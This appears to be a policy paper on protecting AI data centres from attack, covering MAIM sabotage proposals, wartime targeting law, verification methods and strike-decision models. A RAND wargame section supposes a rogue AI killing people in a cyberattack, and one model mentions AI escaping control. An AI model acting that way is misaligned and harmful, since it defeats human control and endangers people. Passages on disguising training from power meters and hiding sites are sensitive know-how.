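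The study's nine main recommendations do not include bombing. The closest is a scenario exercise to test when and how to block a Chinese AGI programme. Stokes also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI, opening diplomatic channels with China, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. That preparation would give Washington an alternative to destroying the technology.

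He mentions bombing in a survey of what a government could do. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes him as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". The passage on sabotage that TechRadar quotes refers to "the leading state's AGI systems", which does not single out China. Beijing would have the same options if the United States were ahead. TechRadar nevertheless presented the survey in its headline as advice to bomb Chinese data centres.

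The press had grounds for making the connection to policy, however. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start working out what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures. Azernews describes this as intelligence to "justify" such measures, while *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), a Taiwanese report from 蕃新聞, describes it as intelligence to judge whether they are necessary. The difference matters because an agency looking for a justification will probably find one. An exercise on when and how to intervene has a similar bias unless the players are free to conclude that they never should.

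William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, called it extremely reckless to attack data centres for what they might one day do. Stokes himself accepted that strikes could lead to full-scale war.

Global Times stressed that China and the United States are both nuclear powers. It noted that Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official, had helped found CNAS, and suggested that the think tank's extreme ideas could reach government. It predicted that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label other countries' supercomputers, chip plants and power grids a "strategic threat".

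According to 蕃新聞, Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and against targets in the United States. He also called for a larger nuclear arsenal. He said he wanted to prevent a war by making the consequences of an attack clear.

He no longer edits the paper and does not speak for the government, so this is not Chinese doctrine, but it shows how a Chinese commentator might combine threats against the AI sector with punishment well beyond it. It also suggests that American data centres in places such as Johor could become targets if a site in China were struck. At the time, however, the two governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety.

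### Chinese practice

Chinese practice is easier to see than Chinese doctrine, and the clearest example of hardening is at military airfields. CNAS's *The United States Can’t Afford to Not Harden Its Air Bases* (2025) calculates that the concrete China has used to harden its air bases could pave a four-lane highway from Washington to Chicago. China evidently believes in passive defence and is willing to pay for it. But this hardening was built for aircraft, and it does not show that China will also protect commercial chips.

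Many of China's data centres are far inland. The government's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan, launched in 2022, steers construction towards regions such as Inner Mongolia and Guizhou, mainly for their cheaper land and electricity. Huawei's site at Horinger is in one of the plan's clusters. The internet company Tencent also has a data centre in tunnels in a Guizhou hillside. Inland sites are harder to reach from ships and aircraft off the coast, and tunnels protect against many weapons, but neither the locations nor the tunnels are good evidence of a military plan to protect AI training.

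On the offensive side, Chinese military writers have long described modern war as a contest between systems, in which each army tries to paralyse the other's information networks. Under this approach, a data centre supporting American operations would be an obvious target. It is less clear that the approach covers bombing a private laboratory to stop its research.

China has also prepared to disrupt the services that data centres need. In February 2024 CISA reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years, in order to disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. The American Security Project says the campaign compromised about 200 organisations, and that the hackers spent ten months inside a small Massachusetts utility that supplies both electricity and water. The known victims were infrastructure operators,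 not AI companies. Still, an attacker with this kind of access might be able to shut down a data centre by disrupting these services, which thick roofs and air defences would not prevent.

### How protected computing can support an attack

Protecting a data centre also protects whatever its owner uses it for. RAND advises American planners to consider how passive defences might contribute to "war-winning capabilities" as well as to deterrence. It made a similar distinction in the Cold War memorandum that recommended hardened data processing. RAND asked whether large numbers of hardened missiles would be enough to deter a nuclear war, and separately considered active and passive defences as ways to limit the damage if war came anyway.

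Protecting data centres can turn an attack that looked unwise into a practical one, even if the state adds no weapons. Suppose a state has 100 units of computing, needs 60 for an offensive, and expects the enemy to destroy 70 in reply. The offensive would stall with the remaining 30, so the state may decide not to begin. If protection reduces the expected loss to 30, the state can attack, absorb the reply and carry on with 70.

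How much protecting a data centre helps an offensive depends on the work done inside. Copies of hospital records add nothing to an offensive. A system that picks targets for missiles is part of the attacking force, and protecting it is similar to protecting a command post. Training AI models falls between the two, since a protected training site does little for current fighting but may produce the software for future weapons.

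The AGI Rideout strategy raises the same problem, because it pairs resilient computing with countermeasures against an enemy's AI-enabled forces. Frelinger and Mueller intend this to deter aggression, but a state that could preserve its computing and defeat its rival's AI-enabled weapons would also be better able to attack.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

Before a war begins, the main legal question is whether a state may use force at all. The UN Charter prohibits it, with an exception for self-defence against an armed attack. Training a model is not an armed attack, so a government that bombed a rival's laboratory in peacetime would struggle to justify the attack legally, even if it sincerely feared the resulting model.

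Once a war is under way, the law of armed conflict applies to both sides, whoever started it. It divides objects into civilian objects, which neither side may attack, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This test comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States, Israel and Iran have not joined. Klonowska and Schmitt explain that the treaty's main targeting rules still bind all three states as customary law.

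A data centre that processes military intelligence or runs AI for choosing targets would clearly contribute to military action, but one that stores personnel records for park rangers would not. The prevailing view is that an attacker must treat a site as civilian if in doubt. Iranian media said the strikes were meant "to identify the role" of the Amazon centres, which would be unlawful because an attacker must establish a site's role before attacking it. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the strikes likely war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt more cautiously say that the strikes were illegal if no armed force was using the sites or was almost certain to use them later.

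Lawyers disagree about when expected military use makes a building a lawful target, which is particularly important for large AI sites. Klonowska and Schmitt say that a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon does not make an Amazon building a target, because the building itself must serve the military or be certain to do so later. In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of the US Military Academy interpret the rule more broadly. They argue that a contract for military use can be enough to show what an enemy intends, and that specialised computers with exceptional processing power might be lawful targets because an enemy could turn to them in a war.

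A commercial site that trains chatbots keeps its protection under the narrower reading until there is firm evidence of military use, but under the broader reading its size and power could help qualify it as a target from the first day of a war. Alcala and Nasu add that nobody should presume a data centre is a target, and that a commander must still assess each case in good faith.

Past military use alone does not make a data centre a military objective under either reading. Klonowska and Schmitt think a site that trained a military model last year is no longer a military objective if it now does only civilian work and no change is planned. An attacker that wanted to slow an enemy's AI research in general would have trouble meeting the requirement for a definite advantage, because the gain would depend on discoveries nobody had yet made.

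Storing copies of data elsewhere can also affect whether a data centre is a lawful target. Alcala and Nasu argue that destroying a server may offer too little military advantage to be lawful if the same information is stored elsewhere. Klonowska and Schmitt think the strike would still offer a definite but smaller advantage, which the attacker would have to weigh against the harm to civilians. Dispersal therefore gives a data centre some legal protection as well as physical benefits. The legal protection is weaker against an enemy that plans to destroy every copy, which can argue that each strike contributes to the whole campaign.

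### Proportionality and shared sites

Some ways of attacking a lawful target may still be unlawful. The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule sets no fixed ratio, so a commander has to judge before the attack, using the information available, and must take feasible precautions to reduce the harm.

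A data centre that serves both an army and a bank is a military objective, because the law has no intermediate category. States and lawyers disagree about whether damage to the bank's servers counts as civilian harm. Klonowska and Schmitt describe the American and Israeli position as treating an indivisible object as a single target, so that damage to its civilian parts does not count. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that an attacker must count damage to the civilian parts and try to spare them, a view that also has wide support.

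Suppose an army uses 5 per cent of a data centre's servers and civilians use the rest. Under the American view, an attacker could ignore the destruction of the civilian servers when judging proportionality. Under the Red Cross view, that loss would count and might make the bombing unlawful, particularly if the army could move its work elsewhere within an hour. The attacker would also have to consider a narrower method, such as a cyber operation against the military servers alone.

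Both views require the attacker to consider deaths, injuries and damage that the outage would foreseeably cause outside the building. A strike that shut down hospital equipment would count for much more than one that stopped people ordering food. States disagree on whether data is an "object", as UNIDIR (2026) sets out, so it is unsettled whether deleting civilian data counts as damage. If data is not an object, deleting a country's land records might count for less than destroying the disks that held them.

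Separating military from civilian work makes these judgements easier. A purely civilian site keeps its protection, and an attacker cannot cite a small military tenant as a reason to destroy it. The military site becomes a clearer target, but its government can defend it as it would a command post. Governments are also expected under the law to keep military objectives away from civilians where feasible.

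Separating military from civilian computing is useful only if an enemy can see the separation, which is difficult in commercial clouds because operators move jobs between buildings for efficiency. An enemy that knows an army uses a cloud region, but not which building, should presume that each building is civilian unless it has information to the contrary. In practice, it may treat them all as suspect. An army might even prefer to stay mixed in with civilians, hoping that the Red Cross view would restrain its enemy. This would endanger the civilians, especially if the enemy takes the American view.

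## Whether rivals can see protective measures and judge their purpose

In wartime, an enemy that cannot tell a military data centre from a civilian one may attack both. In peacetime, a rival has to guess why a government is burying or spreading out its AI data centres, since the same building work could be either a precaution or preparation for a bid for dominance. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this kind of problem in 1978.

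### Two questions about any defence

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether defence has the advantage over attack and whether other states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. If both are true, states can protect themselves without alarming anyone. If neither is true, even states that only want to keep what they have will arm like aggressors, and in a crisis each will be tempted to strike first.

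Jervis judged which side has the advantage by asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its opponent spends on attack. For data centres, the answer depends on the attacker. Burying a gigawatt site might add $12 billion or more to its cost, so a country that already owns deep-penetrating bombs and the aircraft to carry them can threaten it fairly cheaply. A country with neither could easily spend as much as the defender did. Dispersal favours the defender only when the attacker is short of weapons or information.

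Jervis considered fortifications the clearest case of a defensive measure, because a fort cannot advance into another country. But forts can still help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected that fortifying Germany's western border would prevent France from aiding Central European countries, which would then have to rethink their policies. A data centre cannot advance either, but its owner can copy software developed there into weapons anywhere. A rival may therefore recognise that the walls are defensive without knowing what they protect.

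Burying data centres sends a clearer signal than dispersing them. Jervis noted that states worry more about a rival's projects when those projects have no commercial value. Companies already build AI data centres in several places because no single place has enough power, so rivals can infer little about a government's intentions from dispersal. Companies have few commercial reasons to build underground, so a deep bunker suggests that its owner expects an attack, but it doesn't show whether the owner has done anything to provoke one. Since the drone strikes of 2026, owners have been able to explain nets and thicker walls more easily than 100 metres of rock.

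Better information would not necessarily calm a rival, because if the two governments' aims conflict, it may confirm their fears. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls his surprise on realising that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War.

### What outsiders can observe

Large surface sites are hard to miss. A news report led Epoch AI's researchers to search satellite images of Madison County, Mississippi, where they found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They identified the buildings there by comparing them with an Amazon data centre in Indiana. The researchers look for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. In China the substation is often inside a building, but the cables still come out of it. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI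 computing, with a likely range of 30 to 79 per cent. The range is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how much AI computing exists.

Smaller data centres are harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough power to run 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers, which would make it stand out, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one. A one-megawatt data centre can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller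 ones.

Electricity records can help identify data centres, because they draw nearly constant power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the American government has identified 137 such mines. To get the records, a foreign government would also need the power company's cooperation or a spy inside it.

Rivals can also look for hidden data centres by tracing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If one owner had all of these remaining chips, they might fill a site as large as Colossus 2. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that suppliers' records of other specialised equipment could also reveal a hidden site.

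People are another source of information, especially at training sites, which need constant attention. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a run in which Meta trained a large model on 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected stoppages in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A secret site would therefore need technicians and regular deliveries of parts, and any of the people involved might talk.

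### What burial and dispersal hide

Burying a data centre hides the size and layout of its halls and whether there is room for more chips, but not necessarily the digging. Private analysts have used commercial satellite images to spot new tunnels at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), and governments have other ways of detecting underground construction. But an owner could disguise the work as mining. Teague and colleagues think this is a more likely way to hide computing than putting it underwater, and that using an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier still.

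Once a large underground site is running, its heat is usually the main giveaway. A coastal site might hide its heat by releasing warm water offshore. Teague and colleagues calculate that 200 megawatts of heat, released from a cluster 100 metres wide, would warm the top 10 metres of the sea by no more than 0.3°C in a current of 0.17 metres per second. That is within natural variation. To keep to the same limit in the same current, a gigawatt site would need outlets spread across about 500 metres. Its owner would still have to lay the pipes and bring in a gigawatt of electricity without raising suspicion about their purpose.

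Dispersal hides the total amount of computing better than burial does. Splitting Colossus 2's capacity into sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents would require 110 sites, each near the limit of what satellites can reliably find. But keeping them all secret would be hard. If each site independently had a 2 per cent chance of exposure in a year, outsiders would have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one that year. A rival that discovered one secret site would have to guess how many others there were, and might guess far too high.

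Even at an open site, outsiders usually cannot see which model the chips are training. They may not know whose model it is either, because agreements to rent computing are often secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from others. The cooling equipment at the largest AI sites now makes them easier to identify, but images of it cannot show whether the chips are running a chatbot or an AI that is designing its successor.

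Physical protection does little to stop a spy from reading a laboratory's internal messages, which may reveal more about its research than satellite images could. But owners who fear attack will probably improve their cybersecurity while they fortify their buildings, so a rival may lose its best source of information just as it sees construction begin.

### Whether deterrence by sabotage needs too much information

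A government that threatens to sabotage dangerous AI projects has to recognise them in time. In his AI Frontiers essay of August 2025, Jason Ross Arnold argued that this is MAIM's main weakness. A false alarm could start a war over a harmless project. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, for instance, Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence. A missed warning could leave a rival dominant before anyone tried to stop it.

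Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can achieve more with the same hardware. Progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow. Research takes place at many companies and sites. Spying on a rival's progress also looks much like stealing its secrets, so monitoring could raise tensions.

His main example of a better algorithm is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost much less than leading American models and surprised officials in Washington. But DeepSeek had published the model R1 was based on, along with a technical report, a month earlier. The surprise therefore shows that governments can overlook public information as well as fail to obtain secrets.

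MAIM's proponents have answers to some of these problems. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that states need ways to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones, and suggests that in the far future AI could help verify dispersed projects. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fully automated AI research to last for months, which would give spies time to notice it.

That answer is reasonable for a project at a few enormous sites with poor security, but much weaker for a dispersed one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. A government could keep its large training sites visible while doing its most important work at small ones. Arnold is also right that AI-assisted verification may arrive too late, because the systems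 needed to build it might come from the race it is meant to control.

Washington probably finds it harder to learn about Chinese laboratories than Beijing does to learn about American ones. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, although Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing their models. If American laboratories became as secure as he would like, China would lose some of its advantage and might become more anxious.

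### China's tunnels and America's missile shelters

The Chinese army's tunnels for nuclear missiles show how rivals can misread hidden construction. In 2009 Chinese state media reported that the network was about 5,000 kilometres long. Two years later Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, finished a study of the tunnels with his students and suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. Most other estimates were in the low hundreds. In 2020 the Pentagon put the total in the low 200s.

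Karber's critics pointed out that a tunnel's length is weak evidence of what is inside. China had produced only enough plutonium for several hundred warheads. The high estimate still had political effects. In a law signed in January 2013, Congress ordered the American command responsible for nuclear forces to report on the tunnels and on whether conventional and nuclear weapons could neutralise them. China has since greatly enlarged its arsenal, so there was some reason to worry about its intentions, but the tunnels were a poor guide to the number of warheads.

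A large underground AI site could lead to the same mistake. Analysts who knew only how much rock had been removed might assume that chips filled the whole space. Counting the chips a country had made or imported would set an upper limit, as China's plutonium did for its warheads. This limit would be looser than the one for warheads, because companies replace chips every few years and better software gets more out of each one.

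The American MX missile plan shows that a government can hide the location of its weapons without hiding their number. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter approved a scheme to put 200 missiles in 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, with one missile in each group of 23 shelters. Trucks would move the missiles around so that Soviet planners could not know which shelters were occupied and would have to attack all 4,600 to destroy the 200 missiles.

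Soviet satellites would still have been able to count the missiles. The Air Force planned to assemble them in the open and take each one to its group of shelters along a special road. It could also open ports in the shelter roofs to show that only one of the 23 shelters in a group was occupied, then close them and move the missile again. Nobody tested the arrangement in practice because President Ronald Reagan cancelled it in 1981 after strong local opposition and complaints about the cost.

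An AI developer could do something similar by declaring all its chips but not which sites are training its most advanced model. A rival could check the total without learning which site to bomb. Moving training between sites would be easier than moving a missile, and the other sites could serve customers instead of standing empty. But this arrangement would satisfy only a rival that wanted to limit the amount of computing, not one that wanted to be able to stop the training run.

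### Declared sites, inspections and meters

The most direct remedy is for governments to tell each other where their AI data centres are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which large data centres could stay in private hands and in their present locations if members could monitor them. This would work at a hardened site, since monitors could watch what goes in and out. Monitoring dispersed computing would take more work, because 110 small sites need far more monitors than one large one.

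Declaring the locations of data centres also gives rivals a list of targets, but for the largest sites it adds little to what satellite images show. It reveals much more about small sites, which depend on going unnoticed. Disclosure is less dangerous for hardened sites. The United States and Russia have long exchanged the locations of their missile silos, which rely on concrete rather than secrecy for protection. A government that wants both protection and openness therefore has a reason to prefer hardening to concealment.

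It is harder to prove that there are no undeclared sites. According to the proposed treaty, this is a significant challenge, though intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner who is trying to hide could keep a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents secret, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

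Inspectors could check declared sites for hidden rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear plants against their designs, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests doing the same for data centres. At an underground site, inspectors would need to start before the builders had closed off any tunnels. They would also learn where the shafts and cable entrances were, which would help an attacker. In 2025 American bombs reached the halls at Fordow through existing openings. An inspectorate could reduce this danger by keeping the drawings on site and reporting only whether the building matched them.

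Inspectors could look for AI training by measuring a data centre's electricity use instead of examining its computers. When chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. The cycle usually repeats about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a program that tracks this cycle even when its timing drifts. In simulations of operators who were not trying to hide, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

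The most effective disguise tested was to vary the amount of work in each cycle. This hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations from the detection program, but the program still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs over a day. In small training experiments, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result. The detection method has not been tested at a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could trigger false alarms.

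Rock and concrete would not affect such a meter, provided it covered every cable and any generators inside. Dispersal would make it less useful. The rhythm might still be visible at each site where chips worked closely together, but sites that only generated attempts for reinforcement learning would probably look like inference. In INTELLECT-2, those sites did four-fifths of the computing. Metering also conflicts with the MX approach, because a rival that saw the readings would know which sites were training models. If both governments trusted an international body with the site readings, it could publish only national totals.

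### Checks built into the chips

Chips could help verify their own location. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends a chip a message and times the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than a millisecond, the chip must be less than 100 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

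This would work underground, where satellite navigation signals do not reach, and at any number of dispersed sites. A circle 200 kilometres across is too large to aim a missile at, though it would tell an attacker where to look for a site big enough to show up in satellite images. The main weakness is that someone might extract a chip's secret identifying key and use it to answer from somewhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent this.

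*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious way to prove what an AI chip has done. A small processor would sit between the chip and the outside world, inside a sealed case. It would record the chip's work, sign statements about it, and erase its keys if anyone tried to open the case. The processors could combine their records, so a government could prove that a model had used less than an agreed amount of computing without revealing the exact amount or the model's design.

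This comes closest to what the MX plan offered. In principle, the signed statement could cover chips at dozens of buried sites without revealing which sites had done the computing. It would also reveal something about the model, which satellites cannot do. No such system exists at the necessary level of security, and Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions might have to compromise. A limit on computing would also miss a dangerous model whose abilities came from a better algorithm.

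Rivals would also have to trust the factories. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that inspectors thoroughly test one chip in every thousand. If a manufacturer tampered with 1,000 chips, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of them. If it tampered with 10,000, they would almost certainly test one. They would still have to recognise the fault. Large-scale cheating would therefore be much riskier than small-scale cheating.

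The system would also need a register of chips and data centres, to stop owners from stockpiling older chips that lack the guarantees. A register that included addresses would be another target list. Governments could share only the number of chips in each country, but inspectors would then find it harder to notice missing chips.

### Talks and the incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to any of these checks. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping decided to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At their summit in Washington in September, they formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange is due by November.

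The US and Chinese announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China wrote "AI". The White House did not say when the two countries' communication channel for AI incidents would open. It is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

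A communication channel between governments works whether a data centre is buried, dispersed or in an open field, and it doesn't reveal the site's location to an attacker. It would be most useful when a government had to interpret an incident quickly. If a fire stopped an American training run, for example, Washington could ask Beijing what it knew before deciding that the fire was sabotage. Beijing might lie, but the call would still gain time, and Beijing could lose some trust if investigators later proved its denial false.

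The dialogue could also deal with construction before it caused alarm. A government that planned to put a data centre underground could announce the location, the expected power supply and the reason for digging, and invite questions. Iran, by contrast, declared Fordow only after years of work. An early announcement would spare analysts from working out the purpose of a secret excavation, though it would not prove peaceful intentions. Early disclosure would suit a hardened site better than a network of small sites whose safety depended on keeping their locations secret.

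### How to find out what states infer

There is little public evidence of how governments interpret a rival's protected data centres. Russia's plans are a poor test because Ukraine was already attacking Russian sites when Moscow drew them up. The UAE's plans are a better test because several governments that are not at war with it will watch the work. If those governments treat an underground extension to the campus as a response to Iranian drones, that would suggest that a recent attack makes fortification easier to accept. It would be weaker evidence of how Beijing would see an American bunker, because the UAE is not a contender for military dominance.

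Intelligence assessments would be better evidence than speeches. If analysts raised their estimates of a country's computing after it started digging, without any new information about its chips, they would be repeating the mistake about China's tunnels. A military budget that included more penetrating bombs, with underground data centres among the stated reasons, would also show that a government saw the digging as a threat and not merely as a precaution.

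Such documents usually stay secret for decades, but an experiment could start now. Researchers could give American and Chinese analysts the same description of a new AI site, varying only whether it was buried, whether the owner had announced it in advance and whether inspectors could enter. The analysts would estimate the likelihood that the owner was seeking dominance and recommend a response. If burial caused alarm only when the owner kept it secret, governments could fortify their sites and limit the alarm by announcing the work. If announced and inspected bunkers caused just as much alarm, openness would not solve the problem.

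## Whether protection encourages or discourages a first strike

A government that sees a rival digging a bunker for its data centres can attack during construction, attack afterwards or leave the sites alone. Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed, but may also convince the government that its rival is seeking dominance. The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how this fear could raise the risk of an attack by more than the protection lowers it.

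### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a state strikes if *p* × *q* × *V* is greater than *C*. Here *p* is the chance that the strike works, *q* is the chance that the rival would otherwise gain dominance, *V* is the loss the state fears if that happens, and *C* is the loss it would suffer from the war.

Let *V* be 100, *C* be 20 and *q* be 0.3. If the rival's data centre is exposed and *p* is 0.8, a strike is worth 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24, which is more than *C*, so the state strikes. Hardening that cuts *p* to 0.3 reduces the value to 9, and the state holds back. But if the hardening also convinces the state that *q* is 0.7, the value rises to 21 and the state strikes. A strike is worth most while the bunker is unfinished, because *q* has already risen to 0.7 but *p* is still 0.8, which gives a value of 56.

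| Rival's site | *p* | *q* | Value of a strike | Strike if war costs 20? | Strike if war costs 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 0.8 | 0.3 | 24 | Yes | No |
| Finished bunker, no added alarm | 0.3 | 0.3 | 9 | No | No |
| Finished bunker, added alarm | 0.3 | 0.7 | 21 | Yes | No |
| Unfinished bunker, added alarm | 0.8 | 0.7 | 56 | Yes | Yes |

The last column is probably closer to the real world, since no government has yet bombed an exposed data centre to stop a rival from reaching AGI. If the state's loss from war is between 24 and 56, it tolerates both the exposed site and the finished bunker, and attacks only during the bunker's construction.

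The RAND researchers who favour protection are mostly concerned with *p*, while MAIM's proponents worry that fortification would raise *q*. Both effects can be real. If the loss from war is set at 20, a finished bunker prevents an attack as long as the state estimates *q* at below about 0.67. The two schools therefore need to know how far building a bunker would raise a rival's suspicions, and there is very little evidence about that.

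### Why construction is the dangerous period

If war itself brings a loss of 20, striking the bunker before it is finished yields a net gain of 36, compared with only 1 afterward. The owner could promise not to misuse its protected computers, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once the state could no longer reach them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and a 1995 article by James Fearon made it a standard explanation for preventive war.

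However, a half-built bunker contains no chips, and the owner's AI work continues at older surface sites. Bombing the excavation would keep future computing exposed, but an attacker would also have to bomb the working sites to stop the current programme. The dangerous period therefore lasts until the owner has enough computing underground to continue its AI work without the surface sites, which could be long after the builders finish the first tunnel.

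The model also assumes that a war costs the same whether or not the strike works. In a nuclear first strike, failure is much more expensive, because the enemy still has weapons to fire back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for this case. If π is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of attacking, a state is indifferent between striking and waiting when the prize is worth

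*V\** = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

With *I* at 10 and *D* at 50, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 25 when π is 0.8, or 150 when π is 0.3. In the model above, an alarmed state values stopping its rival at 70 (*q* × *V*), so it would attack the unfinished bunker but not the finished one.

An attack on data centres falls somewhere between the two versions. Even a strike that destroyed every chip would leave the owner's missiles intact, so the attacker could still face retaliation. If the strike failed, the attacker would face an angry rival whose AI programme was still running. The worse the consequences of a failed strike, the stronger the case for a finished bunker, but this does little to reduce the risk of an attack during construction.

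### What game theory adds

Only one state makes a choice in the strike model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), instead treats the race as a game between the United States and China. Its simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Economic growth is highest if both countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other, because neither can do better by changing its own choice alone.

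To see why, suppose each country gets a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a country that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 4 and leaves the rival with 0. Each country does better by sabotaging, whether the other cooperates (4 instead of 3) or sabotages (1 instead of 0), so both sabotage and get 1.

Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that follow an AGI breakthrough. Each strengthens the incentive to compete. This is surprising for repeated play, because players who expect to meet again can normally punish each other for cheating. It may be because a country that wins the race outright no longer has to fear the next round. Cooperation becomes more plausible when Root includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

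If both countries hardened their sites well enough to cut the payoff for sabotaging a cooperative rival from 4 to 2, each would do better to cooperate and keep its payoff of 3, provided it expected the other to do the same. If only one country hardened its sites, it could still get 4 by sabotaging the other and would have less to fear in return. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. One-sided protection makes the motive to secure those advantages more dangerous.

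*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents an earlier RAND model without strikes or sabotage. Two countries choose only between a baseline pace of development and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI, and each country's payoff depends on whether it is the one that does. Both tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

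The gap between *A* and *B* is close to the strike model's *V*, the loss from letting a rival win. Racing and attacking therefore both look more worthwhile to a government that believes AGI will bring an enormous advantage. A government that exaggerates that advantage to justify spending on its own programme may also give its rival a reason to bomb it.

### What players did in RAND's exercises

According to Girven, RAND researchers ran 52 exercises in a year, using nine scenarios about AGI crises. Each exercise lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Players usually acted as the US president's senior security advisers, heard about a crisis, recommended a response, and then responded again after a new development.

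In six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots, players learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government help. RAND reports that players who believed in a lasting first-mover advantage more seriously considered options that could undermine stability with China. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The players had the same briefing, so the value they placed on AGI depended heavily on what they already believed about it.

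Uncertainty made players more aggressive in the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025. The 50 players included 17 current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Players said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would require pre-empting China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, however, the United States would urgently need China's help. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed players towards preventive action.

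They considered isolating compromised data centres to contain the damage, which did not involve attacking a rival's sites. A direct test of the model would give different groups the same intelligence about a Chinese AI programme, except that the data centre would be exposed in one version, half buried in another and fully underground in a third. If players attacked the half-buried site more often than either of the others, that would support the idea of a construction window.

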